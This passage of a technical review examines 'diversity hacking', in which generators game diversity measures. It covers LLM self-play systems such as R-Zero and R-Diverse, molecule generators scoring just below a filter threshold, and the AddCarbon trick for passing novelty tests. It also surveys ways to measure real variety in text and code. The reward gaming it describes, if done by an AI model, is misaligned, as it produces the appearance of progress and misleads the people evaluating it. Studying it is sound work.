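The embedding scores are good evidence about R-Zero and much weaker evidence about R-Diverse. For R-Zero the code embedding is a held-out measure, meaning one used to check a run and never included in its reward, so the rise in repetition cannot come from training against it. R-Diverse trained against the same embedding. Its cross-round repetition score is the memory penalty without the thresholds, and its within-round score and the spread of its questions also use the embedding. Training should improve these numbers even if the Challenger has only found questions that lead the coding model to write different-looking programs.

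The judge, GPT-4o, is more independent. It compares each new question with the three most similar questions in the memory and decides whether the new one duplicates any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse.

GPT-4o's instructions define duplication very broadly. Two questions count as duplicates if they need the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic, or test the same concept, even when they come from different areas of maths. In doubtful cases, GPT-4o has to lean towards "duplicate". Many problems that a teacher would happily set in the same week would count as duplicates. The 53% for R-Diverse therefore means that GPT-4o judged over half of its questions to still share a technique, concept or structure with an earlier question, not that half are rewordings. Li and colleagues do not report checking these judgements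 against human labels.

The broad definition applies to both systems, so it does not explain the gap between them. The choice of neighbours might explain part of the gap. The three neighbours are the closest ones in the embedding, and R-Diverse's Challenger was trained to produce problems far from earlier ones in that embedding. If the Challenger disguised an old problem well enough to change the program's embedding, the old problem might not be among the three neighbours given to GPT-4o, which would make R-Diverse look better than it is.

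The growing memory has the opposite effect, because even a Challenger that never changed would have more old questions to match with each round. This could explain some of R-Zero's rise, and it makes R-Diverse's fall more impressive.

Li and colleagues also measured the entropy of the Challenger's next-word probabilities. It rose from 0.64 to 0.94 under R-Diverse and stayed low under R-Zero. This measure is not part of the reward, but rewording questions alone can raise it.

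### The run without a repetition penalty

R-Zero's diversity score improved while its underlying solutions repeated. This counts as diversity hacking only if optimising against the penalty caused it, and testing that requires a run without the penalty.

Huang and colleagues trained R-Zero without the repetition penalty. The maths average fell from 49.07 for the full system to 45.76, and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 28.73. But they reported only these scores and did not measure how often the questions repeated a method. Li and colleagues had the tools to measure this, but they do not report a version without any repetition penalty.

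The 3.3-point difference suggests that even the word-overlap penalty helped. It may have kept near-copies from filling the Solver's training set and pushed the Challenger towards at least a few new problems. R-Zero's questions might then have been even more repetitive without the penalty. If so, their rising repetition would be ordinary mode collapse that the weak penalty slowed but did not stop.

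However, the steady fall in the overlap penalty suggests that training was actively changing the wording, because a generator's questions would normally share more words as it narrows. The difficulty reward could also have reduced the overlap, since long, specific questions probably share fewer runs of words than short ones, even without a penalty. In Li and colleagues' examples of R-Zero's progress, a first-round question asks for the number of ways to choose three people from ten, while a fifth-round question asks for a sum over all orderings of the numbers 1 to 10 whose first five entries increase.

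R-Zero is therefore a clear case of a surface measure missing repetition, but we don't yet know whether the penalty caused any of that repetition. Using the code embedding to score the questions from Huang and colleagues' run without the penalty would do much to answer that.

### Replications and competing explanations

The main independent check is *Questioning the Questions*, from October 2026. It comes from a different group than R-Diverse, though that group includes R-Zero's first author. The group ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds and saw the same rise and fall. The score peaked at 49.10 in round 3 and fell to 34.60 by round 10, more than 11 points below the untrained model.

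They also confirmed the growing repetition with a narrower measure. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 200 of the Solver's training questions from each round into types, with the method and round hidden. Two questions belonged to the same type only if they shared a distinctive set-up and asked for the same kind of result, so a common topic or general technique was not enough. The share of questions in R-Zero's five largest types rose from 17.0% in round 1 to 69.0% in round 5. The finding that R-Zero repeats itself therefore does not depend on Li and colleagues' embedding or on GPT-4o's broad definition.

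R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero held up less well. The group rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description and compared each system's best score over five rounds. R-Diverse reached 49.82, 0.72 above R-Zero, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a gap of 3.52. With OctoThinker-3B, a model from another family, the gap was 0.36. The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable, because even the untrained 4B model scored 46.17 in one and 42.58 in the other. The group was also testing R-Diverse as a competitor to its own method. Comparing best scores also does not test R-Diverse's main claim that it keeps improving after R-Zero starts to decline.

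Their own explanation gives repetition a smaller role. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the questions in R-Zero's first round valid, meaning clear, consistent and solvable, but only 39.5% of those in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected filtering by answer agreement to remove bad questions, but only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter were valid.

To test whether this mattered, the group trained the Solver on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired in the second. The Solver averaged 49.91 after training on the repaired set, compared with 46.54 after training on the original. Correcting the questions therefore raised the average by about 3.4 points, without any attempt to make them more varied.

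The group then built R-Quest, which checks questions for both validity and repetition. Its best score over five rounds was 51.64. Removing the repetition check lowered that score by 0.62, and removing the validity check lowered it by 1.37. Over ten rounds, the version with only the repetition check eventually collapsed, while the version with only the validity check declined less and stayed above the untrained model. Li and colleagues stopped R-Diverse after five rounds, so they would not have seen a late collapse of this kind.

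When the group made R-Quest's repetition check stricter, the questions became more varied, but maths performance was lower throughout. The share of questions in the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8% in round 4. The group suspects that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the Solver could still have learned from. GPT-4o's rule, which treats questions that share a technique as duplicates, would count against many of the same problems.

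*Survive or Collapse* (2026) goes further and concludes that filtering the training data determines whether self-play stays stable. In its experiments, self-play collapsed without a strict filter and stayed stable with one, whichever reward was used. R-Diverse is a possible counterexample, since it mainly changed the reward and kept R-Zero's weak filter, but five rounds may be too few to tell whether it avoids collapse.

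Other groups still consider narrowing an important cause. *OCNR*, another 2026 conference paper, attributes the decline to questions narrowing to a small set of familiar problems. Its method trains a detector to recognise previously used questions and rewards the Challenger for writing unfamiliar ones. When the R-Quest group rebuilt this method, its best score on the 4B model was 49.57, between R-Zero's and R-Diverse's.

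*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) acts directly on wording by withholding part of the vocabulary as the generator writes. By the fifth round, this had increased the average embedding distance between questions by 4–6% and a measure of logical difference by 19–68%. Neither increase rules out the possibility that the generator only restyled its questions. The logical measure uses a model to judge whether one text follows from another, so it could rate two exercises as different when they use the same method with different numbers, because neither follows from the other.

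Rising rewards are no more reliable a guide than a falling penalty. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked a self-play system over nine rounds and measured how much learnable structure its tasks contained. The rewards gradually increased while that measure fluctuated, and the paper warns that rewards can improve steadily even when the tasks are degenerate.

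Word overlap does not always mislead, however. In *EVE* (2026), the generator writes programs that edit images, and a second model learns from the results. The BLEU and embedding distances between programs both rose over training. The programs also began to combine operations such as rotation and mirroring in ways not found in the four starting examples. EVE compares the text of the programs, and a new operation usually needs new code.

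## Deciding what counts as the same solution: lessons from molecule design

The two groups that measured R-Zero's repetition differed in how broadly they defined a repeated question. Researchers who use generators to design drug molecules also have to choose how broadly to define a repeat, and one of their standard tools, the "diversity filter", has a setting for this.

The generator in this work writes molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. A scoring function then rates each molecule, often by predicting whether it will act on a particular protein. These predictions are unreliable and laboratory tests are expensive, so a project needs several different kinds of candidate in case one kind fails.

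### How a scaffold filter works

A molecule's scaffold consists of its rings and the links between them, without the side groups. Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design*, built a filter around scaffolds for REINVENT, a molecule generator developed at AstraZeneca. Without a filter, they say, such a generator tends to keep one scaffold and change only the position of a single side group. The filter handles each new molecule in three steps:

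1. It checks the molecule's score, which runs from 0 to 1. A molecule below a minimum, 0.6 in the scaffold version, keeps its score and leaves no trace in the memory.
2. For a higher-scoring molecule, it extracts the scaffold and looks for a bucket with that scaffold as its label. If there is none, it opens one.
3. If the bucket holds fewer than 25 molecules, the new molecule goes in and keeps its score. If the bucket is full, the score becomes zero.

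REINVENT then trains the generator towards a target probability for each molecule c:

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(c) = \log P_{\text{start}}(c) + \sigma\,S(c)\,M(c)$$

Here P_start is the probability under the starting model, S is the score, σ sets the strength of the reward, and M is the filter's output, either 1 or 0. When M is 0, the target equals P_start. A full bucket therefore removes the reward for a scaffold's molecules, and training moves them back towards their starting probability, but no lower.

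### Four definitions of sameness

The narrowest definition counts only identical molecules as the same. REINVENT 4 (Loeffler, He et al., 2024) adds a check for identical molecules to all its scaffold filters, so an exact repeat of a stored molecule gets no reward.

Blaschke and colleagues' basic filter compares scaffolds, including their atoms and bonds. A broader version changes every atom in the scaffold to carbon and every bond to a single bond, then compares the resulting carbon skeletons. R-Diverse does much the same with programs, replacing their names and numbers with neutral labels.

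The fourth definition compares fingerprints, which list the small structural features present in each molecule. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6, which is Blaschke and colleagues' default cut-off for putting two molecules in the same bucket. They also tried comparing the fingerprints of carbon skeletons, so that molecules with similar skeletons share a bucket.

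Suppose the best-scoring scaffold in a run is a benzene ring joined to a piperazine ring. Replacing one carbon in the benzene ring with nitrogen gives a pyridine ring, and the nitrogen can sit in three different positions relative to the join, so there are four scaffolds including the original. If all four score well, a filter that compares scaffolds opens four buckets of 25 and rewards 100 molecules. A filter that compares skeletons rewards only 25, because all four scaffolds have the same carbon skeleton, two six-membered rings joined by a bond.

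Other easy edits still produce molecules that count as different when only skeletons are compared. Adding one carbon to the chain between two rings creates a new skeleton, so four chain lengths would again give 100 rewarded molecules.

| Definition of sameness | Nitrogen replaces a ring carbon | Chain between rings grows by one carbon | Side group changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical molecule | Different | Different | Different |
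| Identical scaffold | Different | Different | Same |
| Identical carbon skeleton | Same | Different | Same |
| Fingerprint similarity | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

A definition can also be too broad. Paracetamol, a painkiller, and adrenaline, a hormone that speeds up the heart, each contain one benzene ring and no other ring. Both scaffold filters would put them in the same bucket, because they differ only in their side groups.

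Ignoring atom types can also remove an essential difference. Thomas, O'Boyle and colleagues (2022) note in *Augmented Hill-Climb increases reinforcement learning efficiency for language-based de novo molecule generation* that a drug acting on the dopamine receptor DRD2 has to form a salt bridge, an attraction between opposite charges, with one part of the receptor. A nitrogen in the drug can supply the charge, but a carbon in its place cannot, even though the two versions have the same skeleton. A good predictor would give the carbon version a low score, which would keep it out of the bucket, so this kind of merging does harm mainly when the predictor misses the difference.

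### What the definitions produced

Blaschke and colleagues compared their filters on DRD2, generating 30,000 molecules with each. They counted a molecule as active if its predicted score was at least 0.7. The last column counts close analogues, which are generated molecules that differ by only a relatively small fragment from a known active in the predictor's training data.

| Filter | Active molecules | Scaffolds | Carbon skeletons | Scaffolds per skeleton | Close analogues |
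|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,143 | 2,635 | 1,949 | 1.35 | 7 |
| Similar molecule | 21,486 | 17,844 | 12,749 | 1.40 | 217 |
| Identical scaffold | 22,312 | 14,850 | 8,220 | 1.81 | 118 |
| Identical skeleton | 22,115 | 19,096 | 12,562 | 1.52 | 61 |
| Similar skeleton | 22,784 | 20,712 | 16,434 | 1.26 | 155 |

Every filter increased both real variety and the number of active molecules. But the filter that compared scaffolds produced the most scaffolds per skeleton, as we'd expect if the generator was swapping ring atoms to open new buckets.

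Swapping atoms is a possible way round the scaffold filter, but the counts don't show that the generator did it. A generator has a reason to swap atoms only once a scaffold's bucket is full, at 25 molecules. The 22,312 active molecules were spread over 14,850 scaffolds, so at most about 310 scaffolds can have had that many. The skeleton filter also lowers the ratio directly, by limiting how many molecules with one skeleton earn a reward. In the same experiment on a serotonin receptor, the ratio was 1.39 with the scaffold filter and 1.34 with no filter.

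A broad definition can also hurt results, though less consistently. The identical-skeleton filter produced about half as many close analogues as the scaffold filter, 61 against 118. For known actives outside the predictor's training data, the counts were 5 and 35. Many close analogues have the same skeleton as the known drug, so the filter may have stopped rewarding that skeleton before the generator found the right atoms. But the similar-skeleton filter is even broader and produced 155 close analogues, so breadth cannot be the whole explanation.

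### Scoring just below the threshold

The filter ignores molecules below a minimum score, so a generator can avoid it by changing its molecules only enough to lower their scores below that minimum. Thomas and colleagues report what looks like a case of this. They trained the kind of generator used in REINVENT with Augmented Hill-Climb, a method that learns only from the best-rewarded molecules in each batch. The score came from docking, a simulation of how well a molecule fits into a protein, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their filter had a minimum score of 0.8 and buckets that held 25 molecules each. Once a bucket was full, the filter reduced the reward for any further molecules in it to zero.

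In runs of 100 updates, the filter prevented most duplication. But in runs of 500, the docking score settled near 0.8 and uniqueness, the share of molecules that are not duplicates, fell. Thomas and colleagues write that the generator appears to have learned to avoid the penalty by producing molecules that score just below the minimum.

A high-scoring molecule that belongs to a full bucket gets zero reward, so it will rarely be among the best in its batch, and Augmented Hill-Climb learns little from it. The best rewards left can then be those just under 0.8, and training makes those molecules more common. The filter doesn't record them, so a molecule that scores 0.79 gets a reward of 0.79 however often the generator repeats it. The generator could instead have lost reward because it kept producing high-scoring molecules for full buckets, but that explains less of what happened. It doesn't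 account for the score settling at the filter's minimum on one receptor after another.

Judging from the plateau and the duplicates, the generator was probably keeping its molecules out of the filter's memory. The repair doesn't settle this, because Thomas and colleagues changed three settings at once. They lowered the minimum to 0.5, doubled the bucket size to 50 and made the penalty grow gradually as a bucket filled. The plateau then disappeared and uniqueness stayed fairly high. A more direct test would change only the minimum and check whether the plateau moved with it.

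Still, the new settings would plausibly help. Under the old filter, a new scaffold had to score at least 0.8 to earn more than a repeated molecule at 0.79. Under the new one, a molecule that stays out of the memory can earn just under 0.5 at most, so many more new scaffolds are worth producing. The gradual penalty also leaves a familiar scaffold some reward until its bucket fills. If a molecule scores 0.9 and its bucket already holds 20 of a possible 50 molecules, it still earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

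This is the best evidence in molecule design of a generator getting round a diversity filter, but the generator repeated the same molecules instead of varying their surface, so a simple count of duplicates revealed the problem. REINVENT 4 also has a minimum score for both its scaffold memory and its memory of exact molecules. A generator could therefore get round its filter in the same way, though Loeffler and colleagues do not describe a run in which this happened.

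### The one-carbon edit

Tests of novelty can be even easier to pass. Many studies call a molecule novel if it is absent from the training set, and unique if it doesn't duplicate another generated molecule. *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Philipp Renz and others, introduces AddCarbon, a deliberately trivial method for passing both tests. It picks a known molecule at random and adds one carbon atom.

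*Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (2023) includes AddCarbon in a common benchmark that compares 10,000 generated molecules with a reference set of about 250,000. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) reports that AddCarbon scores 99.94% for novelty and 99.86% for uniqueness, and notes that its molecules are not practically useful.

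AddCarbon is a fixed procedure, not a strategy a generator learned, so it shows a weakness in the tests rather than an example of diversity hacking. Whether a scaffold filter would treat the edited molecule as new depends on where the carbon is added. Adding it as a side group leaves the scaffold unchanged, so the molecule goes into the same bucket as the original. Inserting it into a ring or a linking chain changes both the scaffold and the carbon skeleton.

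Some recent work relies less on these tests. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) cites AddCarbon as a reason to treat novelty and uniqueness mainly as checks against memorised and duplicate molecules. *Zatom-2* (2026) measures the fingerprint similarity between each generated molecule and its closest training molecule, then subtracts the average from 1. A training molecule with one extra carbon added would usually score low, because the original is still in the training set. *Prospective de novo drug design with deep interactome learning* uses a similar distance and a second score for whether the scaffold and carbon skeleton are new.

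### Counting distinct regions

The usual fingerprint score for variety within a set is internal diversity, the average distance between pairs of molecules, where distance is 1 minus Tanimoto similarity. This average can hide repetition. Suppose a set contains 50 near-copies of one molecule and 50 near-copies of a completely dissimilar one. About half the pairs have a distance near 1 and the rest have a distance near 0, so the average is about 0.5. A set of 100 molecules that are all 0.5 apart has the same average.

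Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Space Has Been Explored?*, propose a count that separates these two sets:

$$\#\text{Circles}(S) = \max_{C\subseteq S} |C| \quad \text{such that } d(x,y) > t \text{ for all } x \neq y \text{ in } C$$

The measure is the size of the largest group of molecules in S that are all more than t apart from each other. With t = 0.4, the first invented set scores 2 and the second scores 100.

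Xie and colleagues require three properties of a good measure. Adding molecules should never lower the score, the score of two merged sets should never exceed the sum of their separate scores, and a pair of less similar molecules should not score below a pair of more similar ones. Internal diversity satisfies only the last property, while #Circles satisfies all three. But these properties don't help a designer choose t, because #Circles satisfies them even at t = 0, where it just counts unique molecules.

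To choose t, they took 10,000 compounds with known biological effects, 200 from each of 50 activity classes, and drew subsets from them. For each subset, they compared the diversity measures with the number of classes it covered. #Circles followed that number most closely overall, and t = 0.75 worked well. This gives the definition of sameness a basis outside the fingerprint, but it requires compounds that someone has already classified by their effects.

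The threshold greatly affects the results. In a search for molecules to inhibit an Alzheimer's-related protein, the generator MARS found about 134,000 unique candidates, and a search of existing databases found 1,250. At t = 0.75, MARS had a #Circles score of 22.6 and the databases had 55.7. At t = 0.70, their scores were almost equal, at 75.3 and 78.0. MARS had no diversity reward in that run, so its many similar molecules are an example of ordinary narrowing.

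When Xie and colleagues added #Circles to the reward, its score at t = 0.75 rose from 22.6 to 30.2. As with R-Diverse's embedding scores, the reward included the same measure that improved. The researchers could not check how many biological functions the new molecules covered, because many of the molecules were not in any database.

Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer (2024), in *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design*, used #Circles to compare molecule generators. They argue that counting unique molecules or unique scaffolds is inadequate because a generator can raise either count with many highly similar molecules. Their filter is also based on distance. Once the generator has found a hit, any later molecule within a distance of 0.7 of it scores zero. The filter has no allowance of 25 molecules, and its radius is large. If the fingerprints are comparable, a molecule with a similarity of 0.4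 to an earlier hit would score zero here, while Blaschke and colleagues' default would give it a new bucket.

Such a strict filter can encourage padding. Suppose two molecules share an active core with 30 features. To be more than 0.7 apart, they need over 100 distinct features between them, so each must add, on average, more than 35 that the other lacks. Larger molecules have more room for such additions.

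Renz and colleagues found that greater diversity often came with larger and less drug-like molecules. Under a limit of 10,000 scoring calls, the best method found about ten times as many diverse hits as a mid-ranked method, but its hits were generally less drug-like. The generators could have padded the same core with extra atoms, or they could have found new active structures that happened to be large. Checking whether the same core recurred inside the larger molecules would help distinguish the two.

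### How strict to make the filter

Thomas and colleagues measured the trade-off between strict and lenient filters in 825 runs on three tasks that took little compute to score. Small buckets and broad definitions of similarity prevented duplicates best. Large buckets and narrow definitions led to higher task scores, probably because the generator had longer to learn which structures scored well. A minimum score above 0.5 gave worse results on all three tasks, which fits the idea that a filter with a high minimum misses too much.

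On one task, penalising exact duplicates was enough to raise the uniqueness measure from 0.19 to 0.87. The penalty removes literal repetition, but the higher score is little evidence of chemical variety, since AddCarbon could score just as well.

Other methods supplement the filter with a second source of variety. *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2024) combines a penalty for similar structures with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar ones. The combination produced more varied active molecules, scaffolds and skeletons, and the paper concludes that no single type of information is enough. *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration* (2025) chooses a varied batch of molecules to score and train the generator on.

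The older measures are still in use. *Beyond Affinity* (2026), a benchmark of 15 drug-design models, reports diversity scores above 0.84 for every model, so the scores hardly distinguish them. SMILES-GA, one of the models, scored 0.90 for diversity but only 0.60 for uniqueness.

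## Measuring content rather than wording in text and code

Fixed rules can extract a molecule's scaffold. No comparable rule extracts the plot of a story or the method of a proof, so measures for text have to estimate the underlying solution from the words. Measures for code can also use the program's structure or what it does when it runs.

### Word overlap

Self-BLEU compares each output in a set with the others using BLEU, the word-overlap score in R-Zero's penalty, and averages the results. A high average means a repetitive set. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, extended the idea to any similarity score between two texts:

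$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)$$

S is a set of n outputs, and the sum runs over all pairs. A set of 100 has 4,950 pairs, but each comparison only counts the short runs of words that two texts share, so the measure needs no model and little compute.

Synonyms, new names, reordered words and padding all raise a diversity score based on wording without changing the content. Wording can also become more varied while content narrows. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Each version wrote 16 stories per prompt. In the version trained to reason before answering, a score that counts distinct sequences of one to five words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from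 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of that rise may be only because the trained model repeats itself less within a story. The training had no diversity reward, so this is not diversity hacking, but anyone who checked only the word score would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

### Embedding distance

The usual embedding measure averages the distance between every pair of outputs. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, use this version:

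$$D(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\min(1,\;1-\cos\theta_{ij})$$

Here θ is the angle between two embeddings. The embedding model runs once per output, so 100 outputs need 100 runs. Comparing all 4,950 pairs then takes only simple arithmetic.

Like internal diversity for molecules, this average cannot tell two unrelated groups of 50 near-copies from 100 answers that are all 0.5 apart. The Vendi score can. It takes the table of similarities between all pairs, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how evenly the outputs spread over independent directions:

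$$\mathrm{Vendi}(S)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The result ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar. The two groups of near-copies score about 2, and the 100 separate answers score about 19.

But the Vendi score depends on the same embeddings, so it has the same errors. Embeddings vary with tone, length and layout as well as ideas, so the same joke told as a limerick and as a formal letter could end up far apart. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues got large distances just by rearranging equations.

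### A test that separates content from form

Tevet and Berant wanted to know whether a diversity measure detects differences in what answers mean or only in how they are phrased. They gave crowd workers a context, such as the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", and asked for five answers that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same workers then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. The wording varied in both sets, but the content varied only in the first. One rephrased set included "Not much." and "It was pretty dull."

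The workers produced 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks. For each measure, Tevet and Berant then found the cut-off that best separated the two kinds; guessing would classify half the sets correctly.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word runs that are distinct | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
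| Human ratings of the whole set | 95% | 81% | 89% |

They chose each cut-off on the same sets that they scored, which somewhat inflates all these figures. The word measure beats guessing because people can hardly say something different without using different words. To remove this correlation, Tevet and Berant built a larger collection and selected a part of it in which the word measure had no correlation with variety of content. All the embedding-based measures did substantially worse on that part, which suggests that their earlier scores had also depended partly on wording.

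Human ratings were the most accurate but also the most expensive, because each set needed ten raters. People also found it hard to judge sets of more than ten answers.

A second experiment varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The word measures followed the temperature more closely than the human ratings did. Raising the temperature may therefore mostly produce new phrasing, so a team that raises it to get different solutions would need to check whether the solutions differ.

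### Counting equivalence classes

Distance measures have no natural threshold at which two answers become different. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as equivalent.

The group labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The paper reports the trained model's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. The model still clearly outperformed BLEU and the other ready-made similarity scores the group tried.

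The classifier then sorts answers into classes:

1. The first answer opens a class.
2. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing class.
3. The answer joins the first class where the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, it opens a new class.

The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and the classifier takes little compute. But the count can depend on the order of the answers and on which class members the procedure draws.

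Ten answers from GPT-4o fell into 2.88 classes on average, and ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into 1.76. GPT-4o's suggested names for a dappled-grey filly included "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" and "Luna Mist". Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. These models are now old, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also finds that the loss of variety from fine-tuning gets worse with scale.

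A high count does not mean the extra answers are good. Llama-3.2-1B produced the most classes, 6.74, but scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a second measure that credits each new class according to its quality. Gemma 2 2B produced 5.66 classes and scored 4.63.

The classifier was trained on ordinary model answers, so its training data included few strange ones. An unusual format or a long irrelevant passage could plausibly make it assign an answer to a new class even when the solution is the same.

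### Judging by method

A large language model can apply a written definition of sameness without extra training, as Lee and colleagues' judge did when grouping solutions. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested six such judges on 100 pairs of programs, with each pair labelled identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. Each judge's labels predicted the others' fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85. AUC is the chance of ranking a different pair above a same pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges disagreed mainly about where a variation becomes a new algorithm.

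Judging every pair of solutions takes a lot of work. The problems in Jangra and Muresan's collection had a median of 185 correct human solutions, which makes 17,020 pairs for one problem. They used less demanding measures to narrow the set to about 19 solutions, then gave the judges only the three least similar pairs.

They also labelled the 7,623 pairs that passed this selection by general approach, specific technique and data structure. In 43% of the pairs, the programs took different general approaches. In 22% they differed only in their data structures, such as an array in one and a tree in the other, and in 9% all the labels matched. Nearly a third of the pairs of supposedly different algorithms could therefore count as the same algorithm under a slightly broader definition.

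An answer's description of its own method can also mislead a judge. A proof might be labeled geometric but solve the same equations as before, or a program's comments might name an algorithm that the code does not use. Removing comments and statements of approach before judging is an easy precaution.

### Comparing programs by structure and behaviour

Code allows more direct comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues break each correct program into the nested parts of its syntax tree and measure how many parts two programs share. A program dependency graph records which steps depend on which values and conditions. Renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines doesn't change the graph, but adding a calculation whose result the program never uses could. Both comparisons take little compute. In Jangra and Muresan's test, the dependency graph agreed with the judges less well (AUC 0.657) than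 a code embedding did (AUC 0.709).

Running the programs avoids some of these problems. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PPM* that comparing text cannot show whether two programs do the same thing, so an evaluator has to run them on test inputs. But every correct solution to a problem gives the same final output. For example, two sorting programs return the same list even if one swaps neighbours and the other merges sorted halves.

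To tell algorithms apart, an evaluator has to compare their intermediate steps. Jangra and Muresan describe a method by Zhang and Lu (2026) that runs two programs and measures how closely their intermediate states match. The method is precise, but it works only for problems whose intermediate steps can be compared. It also requires running every program and recording its states, and extra steps or a different way of storing the same values might disrupt the match. They also describe a method by Narula and colleagues (2026) that identifies algorithms using hand-written patterns, which limited the study to 11 tasks.

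When the generator writes problems instead of solutions, comparing outputs fails in the opposite way, by counting nearly identical problems as different. Chen and colleagues make new programming problems by taking an old one and adding a sentence that asks for a further operation on its result. This suits their purpose of testing models on problems they have not memorised. But if a generator were rewarded for every problem with new outputs, it could keep one problem and add 1 to the answer, then 2, then 3.

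For large-scale comparisons, Jangra and Muresan trained their code embedding on 14,195 pairs judged by language models, which raised its AUC against the six judges from 0.686 to 0.727. They then used Vendi scores computed from the embedding to compare the diversity of human solutions with that of 50 programs from each of 24 models. The human solutions scored 14.27, and the most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84. Special prompting methods raised the best result to about 70% of the human level.

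The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The human solutions come from many programmers with different naming and layout habits, and an embedding with an AUC of 0.727 probably treats some of those differences as different algorithms.

### Measures for stories

A story has no single method to compare, so researchers have to choose particular features. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Both became less varied despite training meant to preserve diversity. The word and embedding scores usually used to check such training do not measure either feature.

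The finding is preliminary, and neither feature covers everything that matters in a story. A generator rewarded for varied arcs could keep one plot and change only whether it ends happily.

Measures of logical difference can miss repeated plots, just as they can miss exercises repeated with new numbers. On the measure Karouzos and colleagues used, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 1.12 for stories, while a version that had kept nearly all the original model's embedding diversity scored 1.15.

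Whether a remedy seems to work can also depend on the task and the measure. When Zhang and colleagues showed three models their own earlier answers and asked for a different one, the number of classes rose to roughly the level of eight human writers. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried a similar request with stories and used a trained model to judge which were most alike. The request helped little overall, and the model-written stories remained much more similar to one another than to human ones. Many NoveltyBench prompts ask for something short, such as an African capital, and avoiding earlier answers to these is easier than avoiding the plots of earlier stories.

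### Calibrating a measure before using it

Published accuracy figures come from other tasks and other definitions of sameness. A team can check a measure on its own task with about 200 labelled pairs:

1. Write down what counts as the same solution, with a few borderline examples.
2. Collect 100 pairs that have the same solution in different words, like the farm and car-park exercises.
3. Collect 100 pairs that have different solutions in similar words. For example, one exercise asks how many ways a club of ten can choose three delegates, and another asks how many ways it can choose a president, a secretary and a treasurer. Order matters only in the second.
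4. Have two people label every pair without seeing the measure's score, and set aside the pairs on which they disagree.
5. Count the errors in each group separately.

Random pairs of outputs would be easier to collect, but most would differ in both wording and solution, or in neither, and even a measure that only counts words can classify those correctly. The table shows invented results for an embedding measure at three cut-offs.

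| Distance above which two outputs count as different | Same solution, scored as different | Different solutions, scored as the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| 0.25 | 34 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| 0.35 | 14 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

At the lowest cut-off, 62 of the 100 rewordings pass as new solutions, so a generator could often get credit for restyling the same solution. With only 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 71%, but even 52% is far too high. At the highest cut-off, the measure detects most rewordings but would penalise over half of the real alternatives. Overall accuracy is nearly the same at the two cut-offs, 63.5% and 64%, so reporting accuracy alone would hide this difference.

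No cut-off in the table is good enough, so this team should try another measure. If a language-model judge made 9 errors in the first group and 12 in the second, it would probably be worth its higher cost. The team should then test the chosen measure and cut-off on fresh pairs, because the best of several settings may have scored best partly by luck.

The error rate for pairs also affects the number of classes counted. Suppose a classifier labels 62% of rewordings as different, and ten outputs all have the same solution. If the classifier's errors are independent, the NoveltyBench procedure finds about four classes on average. At an error rate of 20%, it still finds about two.

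### The objection that no measure of content is neutral

Different people might write different definitions in the first step, so a critic could say that a content measure only replaces one arbitrary standard with another. The disagreements among Jangra and Muresan's judges support part of this objection. Two programs alone don't settle whether a change of data structure makes a new algorithm.

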